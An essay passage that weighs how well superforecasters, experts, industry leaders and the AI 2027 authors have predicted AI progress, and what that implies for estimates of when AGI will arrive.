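There is better evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and it doesn't depend on Todd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Participants underestimated AI's scores on several tests, superforecasters most of all. The Institute reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold by then, which favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, though one question is too little to judge either group on.

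### Predictions from inside the industry

Todd found that company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code fits this well, at least if it is applied only to Anthropic, where it came true about a year late.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and shows a worse record. Five had reached their dates by September 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately collects the loudest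 predictions, which are the ones most of the public hears, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to the industry's ordinary forecasts.

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee notes that the report honestly grades its own forecasts, with two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong, but leaves AGI undefined, so nobody will be able to settle in a year's time whether the prediction came true.

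*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave enough figures to be checked. In its scenario, AI automates research and becomes superintelligent within 2027, which was the group's most likely year at the time, though their medians were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August 2026 the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI had sped up programmers by only 17% of what it had predicted. Revenue has since overtaken the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion.

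This record makes *AI 2027* harder to dismiss as science fiction. So far, though, it has been right mainly about AI getting better and selling well. Its prediction that AI will become superintelligent can't be graded yet.

### From test scores to an arrival date

Forecasters who underestimated progress over the last 18 months aren't necessarily underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI could already manage about three hours in May 2026. Getting from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is five months at METR's recent doubling rate and nine at its slower one. If either trend continues, AI will reach eight hours by early 2027, years before the experts' date.

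A typical expert therefore expected AI to do eight-hour programming tasks in 2030 and AGI to arrive twenty years later. If AI can do those tasks by early 2027, she can keep the twenty-year gap and move AGI from 2050 to 2047. Or she can decide that she underestimates the pace of AI in general. If the remaining progress takes a quarter of the time she expected, AGI arrives in about 2032. She can't choose between these corrections based on her error about the tasks, because the gap reflects her view of what AI would still lack once it could do a day's programming. She can test that view only with evidence about judgement, learning on the job and work that is hard to check.

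For the same reason, good short-term forecasts are weak evidence for early dates. The people who were nearly right about test scores in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. Their success shows that they understood the trends in those tests, but it only slightly strengthens the case for their date.

Most superforecasters qualified through a tournament on world politics, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that they stayed accurate on such questions over several years. No one has tested whether this skill extends to unprecedented events decades away. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how the AI forecasters' accuracy declines on unusual ones.

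### Who becomes a forecaster of AGI?

Every group in the table is also self-selected. Someone who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to found a company to build it, or to spend years modelling its arrival, so the heads of AI companies and the AI Futures Project probably lean towards early dates. Company leaders also have investors to impress, though they see new models months before anyone else. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, so those who forecast AGI are probably unusually interested in it.

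Most things in politics change little from year to year, so superforecasters who expect little change usually score well. This habit probably makes their dates for AGI later. Published AI researchers are a broader group with less of a stake in early dates, but many specialize in one kind of algorithm and rarely think about the whole field. Their 2023 answers are also three years old. In 2022, researchers did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until about 2027.

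The forecasts of Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who have studied AI closely, show how hard it is to correct for these effects. According to 80,000 Hours, the team in 2023 gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, while the superforecasters of 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. Studying AI may have led the Samotsvety forecasters to expect AGI sooner, in which case their opinion deserves more weight, or they may have studied AI because they already expected AGI soon. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts also explains part of the difference.

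One way to use such opinions is to average them with one's own. Someone whose own estimate is 1% might give 20% weight to a group that averages 30%, which raises her estimate to about 7%. Giving the same weight to the institute's panel, at 7%, would raise it to only 2.2%. Both choices are sensible, and which she makes depends on whether she thinks an interest in AI improves people's judgement more than it biases it.

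The November forecasts should not count as several separate opinions, because the AI Futures Project, Christiano and many others revised or announced their dates within weeks of one METR report about one company. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, many of those dates should move later together.
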